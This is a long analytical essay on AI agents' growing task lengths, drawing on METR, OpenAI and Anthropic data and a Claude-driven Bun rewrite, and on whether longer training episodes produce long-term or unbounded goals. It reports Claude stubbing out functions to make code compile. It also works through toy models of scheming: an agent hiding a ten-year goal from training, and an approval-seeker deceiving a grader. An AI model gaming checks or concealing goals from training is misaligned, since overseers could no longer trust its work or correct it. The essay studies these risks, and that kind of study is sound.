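METR responded with harder tests. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update covers publicly available models, so it may lag behind what companies use internally. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes some of the new tasks as far longer than those in the original suite and some as more open-ended. By that account, some capabilities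 are still growing exponentially, but results are weaker where a task calls for judgment. It also gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, which is close to METR's figure for models since 2023 but much shorter than the seven months METR first published for the whole series.

In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting the people who tried and failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only the successful times makes a task look easier than it is.

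An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind, which he could not test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, it has understated how long those tasks would take an ordinary expert. Correcting for that would raise the newest models' horizons the most and make growth look faster.

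There is also some evidence that progress has sped up at one leading company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR spent August to October there, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also warned that the index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

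### Work that needs judgment

That warning applies to much of the evidence on task length. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and those tasks are also convenient for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted for improvement, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up similarly in other areas. Training an agent to choose a research direction is harder because the reward may be unclear or take months to arrive.

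METR's update therefore included work of this kind. In one exercise, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful, but also that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can pass the bar without being worth using, and it is unclear from this second-hand account whether METR meant that. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

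Ordinary software work also differs from METR's older tasks. Drawing partly on the METR paper's own list of limitations, Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Every task in the paper could be scored automatically, and none required an agent to deal with other agents. Few involved using a scarce resource sparingly or had penalties for mistakes. He also argues that the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative. His criticism applies most strongly to reading "12 hours" as half a day of any office job, and less to the trend, because a fixed set of artificial tasks can still show that one model is much more capable than another.

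Another METR experiment compares the cost of progress by humans and AI agents on an open-ended task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which both produce the same improvement, with agents giving better value below it and humans above it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. It let six models spend up to $10,000 a run on computing and other costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

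The contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Tasks in METR's main suite have solutions that somebody already knows how to score, but improving a record that many people have already improved requires a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. The models' returns diminished faster than people's as the budget grew. This is one contest with very uncertain human costs, so the dollar figures are less reliable than the pattern, which METR had also seen in earlier tests.

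### OpenAI's internal research tasks

OpenAI offers a view of agents at work outside a benchmark. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update of November 2026, the company estimated how often agents finished its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but on only 35% of those that involved launching training and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents still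 had trouble planning experiments and judging what research was worth doing. Some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct, so researchers had to supervise the agents closely.

Naam (2026), in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these data to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than Google's. He also finds that the original version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, overestimated real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

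Naam attributes the gap between benchmark results and real work to the need for tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the mess of real work. Lee similarly describes jobs that depend on other jobs and other people, goals that change along the way, and colleagues who may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR accepts that the gap exists, so the dispute is about its size and whether it is growing.

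Part of the gap comes from how each side counts human time. METR's figures are based on how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem. Someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges, and OpenAI's researchers know their own systems well. If they were ten times faster, 16 minutes of their time would count as 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Ten is an upper estimate, though, so the remaining gap could well be larger.

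The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is also partly a projection. METR has not measured every new model, so forecasters estimate the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on that index. Naam's 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of about nine hours, but the highest 80% value he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Some of the difference may therefore come from the forecasters' extrapolation rather than METR's measurements, although newer models would probably score higher than four hours if METR tested them.

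Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Here the threshold makes a great difference. A rough calculation can apply METR's type of curve to the four success rates that OpenAI published, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric middle of each range):

| Success rate | Implied horizon in March | Implied horizon in October | Growth |
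|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | Doubles every 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 30% in 7 months |

The 80% row is extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, and two points per month are too few to test the curve's shape. But the result suggests how both sides could be describing the same agents. Success on long tasks rose quickly, close to the pace of METR's trend, while reliability on short ones may have improved only a little. Naam's slow growth would then reflect the agents' reliability more than the hardest work they can sometimes finish.

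Which success threshold matters depends on the consequences of failure. A researcher who can check an answer in a minute may be willing to hand over a three-hour task that an agent completes 46% of the time, and run it again if it fails. Even an 80% success rate is too low when checking takes almost as long as the work, or when a hidden mistake does lasting damage.

The tasks may also have changed between March and October. As agents improve, researchers may give them vaguer and harder work of the same estimated length, which would hold the success rate down. Researchers may also learn to avoid giving agents the jobs that agents do badly, which would push it up. OpenAI's figures come from real work, but they lack the fixed set of tasks that makes METR's comparisons between models meaningful.

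Both sources show agents finishing longer tasks than they did at the start of 2026. There is much weaker evidence that agents can already be left alone with a week of ordinary work. Developers have considerably extended what agents can do, but many long assignments still need people to break them up, check them or step in.

### What task length leaves out

A long project can often be divided into shorter tasks. Cotra observes that an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month of software work often can be divided, and a project of several years nearly always can. If long projects could always be divided well enough, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make continued progress on a project of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. No agent would need to keep track of the whole project. Cotra doubts that this will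 fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring very long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need alone.

A time horizon also doesn't indicate how long an agent runs. In the earlier database example, the run was much shorter than the task. A run can be longer than the task when an agent monitors the training of a model. The agent may run for days, while the human work it replaces is a few glances at a chart and an occasional restart.

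The score also doesn't show how far ahead an agent's goals extend, because METR's program marks each attempt as soon as it ends. An agent would get the same score whether it left code that would cause trouble next month or took care to prevent that trouble.

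## What developers sell and what customers use

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents for work that would take a person hours or days, and customers are giving those agents larger jobs. This supports the first two premises, that customers pay for longer autonomous work and that developers train and equip agents to do it. But a customer can buy a lot of agent work without leaving any agent alone for long or giving it a goal with no end point.

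Carlsmith expected demand for AI that pursues results such as next year's profit, but not for AI with goals for the far future. A company could give an agent the profit goal, which would be a year-long assignment. Or it could keep the goal and assign the agent shorter tasks that serve it, such as forecasting sales or making the website faster.

Short tasks can also come with demands about the distant future, as in the earlier example of the harmless chatbot. But Carlsmith thought people might prevent distant harm by judging an agent's proposals themselves, in which case the agent wouldn't need to care about that harm. He also thought much of AI safety research didn't particularly require long-term goals, because an agent can look for bugs in a program or run a short experiment without them.

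### What is shipped, internal or planned

The long-running agents on sale are mainly for software work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read, edit and run a customer's code and keep working on their own, and Google released a similar agent, Jules, in 2025. OpenAI now markets this ability for office work too. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, designed it for projects such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo, both of which have a recognisable end.

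OpenAI's internal model for long-running tasks can work for hours, days or even weeks, much longer than earlier models. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a limit in their environment, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have its most ambitious system, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028. OpenAI intends that system to work under human supervision too, but Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans* describes it as able to generate research questions and run experiments with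 less supervision. If it chooses its own questions, its assignment will be more open-ended than the intern's.

Memory between sessions is already common. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in 2024, and Anthropic and Google have since added similar features to Claude and Gemini. Customers can also create a simple kind of memory by having an agent write notes to a file for later agents to read, and those notes could include goals as well as facts.

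Some customers have built agents with standing assignments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that Claude took through the company's API, which lets customers build products on the model. Claude rated each action's autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. The most autonomous groups included monitoring the health of computer systems (8.0), trading cryptocurrency for profit (7.7) and watching email for urgent messages (7.5). None of these tasks has a natural end, and trading for profit has no upper limit either. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and the ratings don't indicate how common such agents are.

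| | Shipped | Internal | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs | Claude Code, Codex, Jules | OpenAI's model for runs of hours to weeks | |
| Memory across sessions | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | | |
| Standing or open-ended objectives | Customers' monitoring and trading agents | | OpenAI's automated researcher, by March 2028 |

### Eleven days of work on Bun

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the job in detail, including what went wrong. Sumner is not neutral, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5.

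Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Zig programmers must make sure a program releases memory it no longer needs, and mistakes in this had caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and says they would never have done it.

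Before starting the main work, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude saved the result as a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of data and recorded the answers in a second file for other agents to use. Reviewing agents checked both files, and Sumner read them too. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.

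The main work ran as about 50 workflows. In a typical loop, one agent did a piece of work, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each.

The first full attempt went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared a copy of the code and kept disturbing one another's changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation then took about two days. None of the new code worked yet, and there were about 16,000 compiler errors. Claude took the instruction to get everything to compile as permission to replace faulty functions with empty stand-ins.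 Sumner added a rule that reviewers must reject code that needed a long comment to excuse a workaround, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The agents then worked through Bun's existing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on 14 May the whole suite passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports. Nobody had deleted or skipped a test. The job cost about $165,000 at list prices. It also introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, and Bun's team has since fixed them all.

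For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the workflows, read their output and had Claude change any loop that produced bad work. Before accepting the new code, he checked that the tests were really running.

The Bun port took 11 days, but no single agent had to run that long or keep the whole translation in view. One agent could translate a file and another could take the next, relying on the guide and the code for continuity. The job also had a definite end that a program could check, unlike a goal such as growing a company. The port therefore demonstrates demand for very large jobs, but it is much weaker evidence of demand for agents that pursue distant outcomes.

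### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each "turn", which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. One turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and by January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

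The rise was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may all have contributed. It concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

Counting turns understates the importance of long runs. If 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, the long turn is 0.1% of turns but about 6% of the working time. Anthropic's figures also cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out agents that work on a schedule without anyone present. Even so, a typical turn lasts under a minute, far less than a day of unsupervised work.

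People supervise differently as they gain experience. Newer users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose to over 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while those who have stopped approving steps watch for trouble and intervene.

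In Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason it stopped was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous, so at least one developer is training agents to hand back control as well as to keep working. But on the API, people had some involvement in only 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Approving every action becomes less practical as the number of actions grows.

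A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026 puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. If most of that is time at the keyboard, users are mostly working alongside the agent.

The jobs people give agents are getting larger. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) used a model to estimate how long a person would need to do the work that individual users requested from Codex. By May 2026, 70.2% of the sampled users had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made at least one estimated to take more than eight hours. The share of users with a request over eight hours had grown fastest, from a low base. A single large request is enough for a user to be counted, so these figures don't show what share of all requests are that large.

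### Spending on many agents at once

OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users of agents. The table shows each researcher's daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The August figures come from OpenAI and the later ones from TechRadar.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
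| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

These researchers work for the company that supplies the agents, so their use may not predict what an ordinary customer would pay for. But when OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

Much of this use comes from running several agents at the same time. In October, researchers used 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per calendar day, or nearly 46 hours of agent work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest. The 46 hours could come from four agents running for over 11 hours each or 16 running for less than three, so the total doesn't show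 how long any agent ran. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point about an earlier figure of 3.1 agent-workdays.

The longer tasks also needed supervision. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

In an extreme case, Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran about 100 copies of Codex at once on his open-source project. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports 7.6 million requests to the model in 30 days, which works out at about 17 cents each. OpenAI paid the bill as a research investment, so it is evidence of what heavy use looks like, but not of what a customer would buy.

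Developers have a financial reason to encourage more agent work, whether the runs are long or short. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* explains that charging by use lets customers spend more as they find more value. At the same hourly price, a hundred agents working for one hour bring in as much revenue as one agent working for a hundred hours.

Recent price cuts favour work with many steps. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Agents reuse a lot of text because the software sends the instructions and earlier work back to the model at each step. Reused text made up 72 billion of the roughly 79 billion tokens in the Bun port. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the price of reused text by 60% and its other main token prices by 20%, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). The port's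 tokens would have cost about $165,000 at GPT-6 Astra's prices and about $104,000 at the new ones, although another model would probably have used a different number of tokens. Developers' customers can get this saving with one agent on a long run or many agents on short ones.

### Finished jobs and open-ended aims

So far, customers mainly want larger jobs finished, often by several agents under intermittent supervision. Long unsupervised runs are a small part of the use that Anthropic and OpenAI have measured.

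People also still choose most of the agents' aims. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by type of work, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. OpenAI suggests to businesses that AI could help a company enter a market it could not previously serve at a profit. Even then, the company could request the market research, software and customer support as separate tasks.

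This division of labour may be changing. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas by talking with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. If developers come to trust agents to choose research questions, they will have a reason to give them more open-ended assignments, as the plan for 2028 already implies.

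A standing objective can still reach the model as a series of short jobs. After the port, Bun's team set up a program that feeds unusual inputs to parts of Bun around the clock. When the program finds a fault, it passes it to Claude, which proposes a fix for people to review. Sumner counts around 15 proposed fixes from 100 billion runs. The search is endless, but an ordinary program keeps it going and Claude receives one fault at a time. The trading and monitoring agents on Anthropic's API might work the same way, or a single agent might pursue the same aim for weeks. Anthropic cannot tell which, because it sees the agents' individual actions but cannot link them into longer runs.

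## What training on longer tasks rewards

A developer can train a model on a whole long job or on its short pieces. The third premise claims that training for long work lengthens agents' goals or removes their bounds. If that is true, agents with longer or less limited goals should score better on long jobs. One small example is mostly enough to work out whether they do.

### A day-long episode

An agent maintains an online shop's checkout page, which keeps crashing and losing orders. In each 24-hour training episode, the agent can make only one of two fixes. It can apply a quick patch that restarts the page after every crash, which earns 1 point at hour 1, or it can find and rebuild the broken part, which earns 3 points at hour 20.

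Suppose three equally able agents all care about how well the shop does, which the points measure exactly. One cares only about the next five hours, one about the next 24 hours and one about the next ten years. The five-hour agent applies the patch, because it doesn't care what happens at hour 20, and scores 1. The other two do the careful work and each score 3.

Developers don't usually line up finished agents and keep the best. They adjust a single model whose behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. If the model chooses the careful work in a share *p* of its attempts, its average score is:

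3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with that average. At p = 0.1 the average is 1.2, so a careful attempt scores 1.8 points above it and a patch scores 0.2 below. The update makes careful work more likely, and the next round makes it more likely still. By p = 0.99 the average is 2.98, and a careful attempt scores only 0.02 above it. Training then has almost nothing left to reinforce, so the model is likely to keep whatever goal it has at that point.

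Training of this kind can remove a five-hour goal, but it has the same effect on a 24-hour goal as on a ten-year one. Both lead to the careful work and score 3, so the updates are the same. Any goal with a cut-off later than hour 20 would also score 3.

The result is similar if the agent's concern fades with time instead of stopping. With an hourly discount factor *g*, the agent prefers the careful work when 3·g^20 is greater than g, which requires *g* to be above about 0.944, an effective horizon of roughly 18 hours. Agents with effective horizons of 20 hours and 14 months both prefer the careful work, so they get the same score.

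The delay between a choice and its payoff matters more than the length of the episode. Suppose an agent watches a checkout page for 24 hours and earns a point for every crash it repairs within five minutes. An agent that cares only about the next five minutes can get a perfect score. Monitoring jobs, which were among the most autonomous uses of Claude that Anthropic found, could easily have this form. If they do, training on them would not select against the most short-sighted goals, no matter how long the job lasts.

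The model could also learn to do the careful work without looking further ahead, because a longer goal is only one of the changes that would produce this behaviour. The model might come to value a thorough repair for its own sake, or get into the habit of finding the cause of a fault before touching the code. Either would earn 3 points even if the model didn't care what happens at hour 20.

### A payoff after the episode ends

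The agent might also have a third option, which is to spend the day starting to replace the shop's whole payment system. This brings nothing within 24 hours but is worth 100 points to the shop at hour 500. The 24-hour agent ignores this option. The ten-year agent takes it, because 100 is more than 3, and scores 0.

| Agent | Choice between patch and careful work | Score | Choice with the hour-500 option added | Score |
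|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-hour goal | Patch | 1 | Patch | 1 |
| 24-hour goal | Careful work | 3 | Careful work | 3 |
| Ten-year goal | Careful work | 3 | New payment system | 0 |
| Ten-year goal, holding back | Careful work | 3 | Careful work | 3 |

The agent in the last row understands that developers will use its score to adjust it. If it takes the 100 points now, the update may remove its concern for the next ten years, so it does the careful work for now and keeps its goal. Carlsmith reserves the word "scheming" for agents that play along with training to gain power later. This agent need not want power, but its reasoning is similar, and developers again can't detect the ten-year goal from the scores.

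Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking the option earns 100 points but makes the agent lose its goal, while holding back lets it take 1,000 such options after training if its goal survives. Waiting is then worth more if the goal has more than about a 0.1% chance of surviving. Carlsmith doubts that playing along would protect a goal well, because training keeps changing the model even when it scores highly, and those changes may affect its goals. With these numbers, though, waiting would still be worth more unless the agent was almost certain to lose its goal. Carlsmith's doubt matters more for an agent that expects only a few later opportunities, or that would have to give up a lot of reward while it waits.

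Before a model understands that developers are training it, it has no reason to hold back from acting on goals that extend beyond the task, and it loses reward whenever such a goal leads it to neglect the task. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. It scores nothing because it spends the time writing a letter asking the world to solve the problem in the next century, which it calculates will make an eventual solution more likely. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an even simpler test, in which a button gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode presses the button, since refusing means giving up reward now for more reward later.

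But training can penalise an over-long goal only if its episodes include such temptations. If the hour-500 option appears in one episode in 1,000, a ten-year goal loses an average of 0.003 points per episode. The five-hour goal in the original example lost 2 points in every episode, more than 600 times as much. If the shop is a simulation that ends at hour 24, the hour-500 option never appears and the ten-year goal loses nothing. Carlsmith also allows for "slack" in training, meaning that goals can survive even if they earn a little less than the maximum.

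Longer episodes therefore discourage goals that are too short much more reliably than goals that are too long. Developers could partly correct this imbalance by deliberately adding temptations like the button to training. Carlsmith is more optimistic about doing this early, before the model has learned enough to hide its goals.

### Practice at thinking ahead

Suppose the developers lengthen the episode to a month, and careful work is rewarded on day 20. The 24-hour goal now scores badly, but a one-month goal and a ten-year goal still score the same. As Carlsmith points out, the main argument against expecting goals that outlast the episode is that training doesn't reward them, and this applies equally to a year-long episode and a five-minute one.

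He still expects long episodes to make such goals somewhat more likely, mainly because they give a model practice in thinking ahead. How much that practice matters depends on how the model's goals are built. If the model had a general-purpose planner with a separate slot for its target, a distant target would fit as easily as a near one. But its motivation may be messier. To pursue a distant outcome competently, it might first need many habits, such as noticing long-term effects, and reasonably accurate beliefs about those effects. Month-long episodes would already have taught it many of these.

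Carlsmith also suggests, more tentatively, that long episodes may lead a model to think more about matters beyond the episode, and that a new goal could then form around those matters. His remaining reason is an intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to drop the limit altogether than one trained to care about five minutes. He can't justify this intuition. He considers simplicity as an explanation, but "five minutes" is not clearly a simpler limit than "a month".

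In the checkout example, these arguments are about which of the tied goals the model learns. Those goals get the same score, so anything that makes one easier to learn could affect the result. This gives Carlsmith's first reason some weight, but it doesn't show the size of the effect, which could be small.

Longer episodes also give a model that seeks reward only within the episode more time to benefit from tampering with its score. Carlsmith therefore expects misaligned models trained on longer episodes to look more like schemers, even if their goals don't extend beyond the episode.

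### Rewards with and without a ceiling

The same method works for bounds on quantity. If the agent in the 24-hour episode finishes the careful repair at hour 20, it could stop, or it could spend the last four hours making the page faster, which would bring in more sales.

If the developers grade the work as pass or fail, a working checkout earns 3 points and extra speed earns nothing. If they use the shop's profit as the reward, each extra hour adds half a point:

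| Agent's goal | Pass-or-fail reward | Profit as reward |
|---|---|---|
| A working checkout, and then stop | 3 | 3 |
| Up to 10 points of profit, and then stop | 3 | 5 |
| As much profit as possible by hour 24 | 3 | 5 |
| As much profit as possible over ten years | 3 | 5 |

Pass-or-fail reward leaves the bounded goal intact because an agent loses no reward by stopping once the checkout works. Rewarding profit selects against that goal because an agent that wants only a working checkout falls 2 points behind, the same gap the five-hour agent faced.

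In the profit column, an agent that wants as much as possible by tonight does just as well as one that wants as much as possible over ten years, so rewarding profit does little to favor long-term goals over short-term ones. It also removes only the bounds that an agent can reach. A goal that is satisfied at 10 points survives because no agent can earn 10 points in a day. If agents became able to earn 50, that goal would lower their reward too, so the same uncapped reward could remove larger bounds as models improve.

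Developers can unintentionally remove the upper limit on what a task rewards. If a grader compares several attempts and rewards the best, an agent can't safely stop at any level, because another attempt may do slightly more. Even a pass-or-fail reward slightly favours an agent that keeps checking its work, like the one in Bostrom's paperclip example, unless developers penalise each check.

How common bounded goals are depends heavily on whether training mostly uses capped or uncapped rewards. Rewards for coding tasks are often capped, because a program can do no better than pass all its tests. The benchmark Vending-Bench scores a simulated business on its final bank balance, which has no upper limit. Growing demand for agents that trade or run businesses would therefore give developers more reason to use uncapped rewards than growing demand for agents that translate software, even if both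 kinds of job took a week.

A capped reward doesn't guarantee a bounded goal, however. In the pass-or-fail column, the agents that want unlimited profit also score 3. A model could have a bounded main goal alongside a weak, unlimited one that never lowers its score. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, and that one is enough to make the whole mixture impossible to satisfy. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, questions whether AIs will have so many different preferences. He adds that one open-ended preference might give an AI some reason to seize power and still be too weak to outweigh its other motives, especially where an attempt would be difficult. His objection is a good one for systems with limited opportunities, but it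 gives no reason to think that capped reward would remove such a preference.

### A forecast as the reward

Training on actual results becomes impractical when the results take long enough to arrive. Carlsmith gives the example of a model meant to maximise a company's profit over the next year. Developers could let it act, wait a year and then reward it according to the profit, but they wouldn't have time to repeat this often enough.

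Developers could instead reward a forecast of the results. Suppose they end the checkout episode at hour 2 and ask an experienced engineer to judge what the agent has begun. She expects the patch to be worth 1 point to the shop, the careful repair 3 and the new payment system 100, and she awards those scores at once. The 24-hour agent still chooses the careful repair and gets 3, while the ten-year agent chooses the payment system and gets 100. The two-hour episode, scored on a forecast, therefore rewards the ten-year goal, which the 24-hour episode penalised when it was scored on actual results.

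If her forecasts were perfect, the agent would receive the same updates as if everyone had waited to see what happened. In symbols, her score for taking action *a* in situation *s* could be written as:

M(s, a) = r + max M(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the immediate result, *s′* is the next situation, and the last term is the score of the best action *a′* available there. That later score includes the one after it, and so on, so M counts everything that can follow, and the engineer's forecast makes the future part of the reward. An agent that always takes the action with the highest M therefore makes the same choices as one that plans for the entire future.

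It doesn't follow that the agent will care about the future, because an agent that wants only the engineer's approval at hour 2 would also choose the payment system and score 100. Which agent scores higher depends on how easily the engineer can be fooled. Suppose the approval-seeker can write a plan that looks worth 120 but would gain the shop only 10. The approval-seeker would score 20 points more than the agent that cares about the future if the engineer believes the plan, and 90 points less if she sees through it.

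Carlsmith compares this with an employee whose supervisor is very good at judging long-term value and hard to manipulate. The employee may get the best reviews by working for the company's long-term profit, without wasting time thinking about the supervisor.

His example of a chatbot that refuses to help with a bomb set to go off in ten years is similar, because a grader who already knows what the bomb would do can score the refusal within seconds.

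Carlsmith sees a further risk even if the model learns a long-term goal, because forecasts are a less precise guide than results. A reviewer may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will do a lot of damage to outsiders along the way. A reward based on the results after three years could take that damage into account. The developers might also want the model to pursue profit honestly but be unable to tell whether it has learned to value honesty. Several long-term goals would then earn the same forecast, including some that nobody wanted. The period the forecast covers, rather than the two-hour episode, would limit how far ahead those goals extend.

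Developers have other ways to meet demand for long projects. Carlsmith thinks the best way to pursue an aim like next year's profit may be to assemble an agent from trained models, without training the whole agent on whether it reaches the aim. Users would state the objective in words, as they do now. Such an agent could still be dangerous, but training wouldn't have selected it for wanting the distant result.

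Carlsmith argues that the commercial incentive is mainly to build AI that safely follows instructions, including instructions to pursue outcomes over some years, rather than AI that wants those outcomes at all times. Training on many unrelated assignments also works against a lasting attachment to any one of them. Suppose the checkout agent's next assignment is to close the shop within a day. An agent that cares about the shop's success for its own sake now has a reason to do the job badly, while one that follows instructions, or merely wants a good score, does not. Varied assignments work less well against a goal that the agent can advance by doing well on every assignment, such as gaining resources for later.

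### A week or a month at most

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks the length of training episodes is a reason to doubt the more alarming predictions. In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that developers could easily train models to be deceptive by accident. But he expected reinforcement learning to use attempts lasting "a week or a month at most", not a year. He emphasised that he was not speaking for Google.

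If that is right, he argued, we should expect a model that takes every opportunity to cheat for a high score at the end of the week. That is very different from a model that wants to take over the world, which would need a goal with a much longer horizon. He accepted that deception learned on fairly short tasks might generalise to long ones. He knew of no argument that ruled it out, but he didn't think we should expect it by default.

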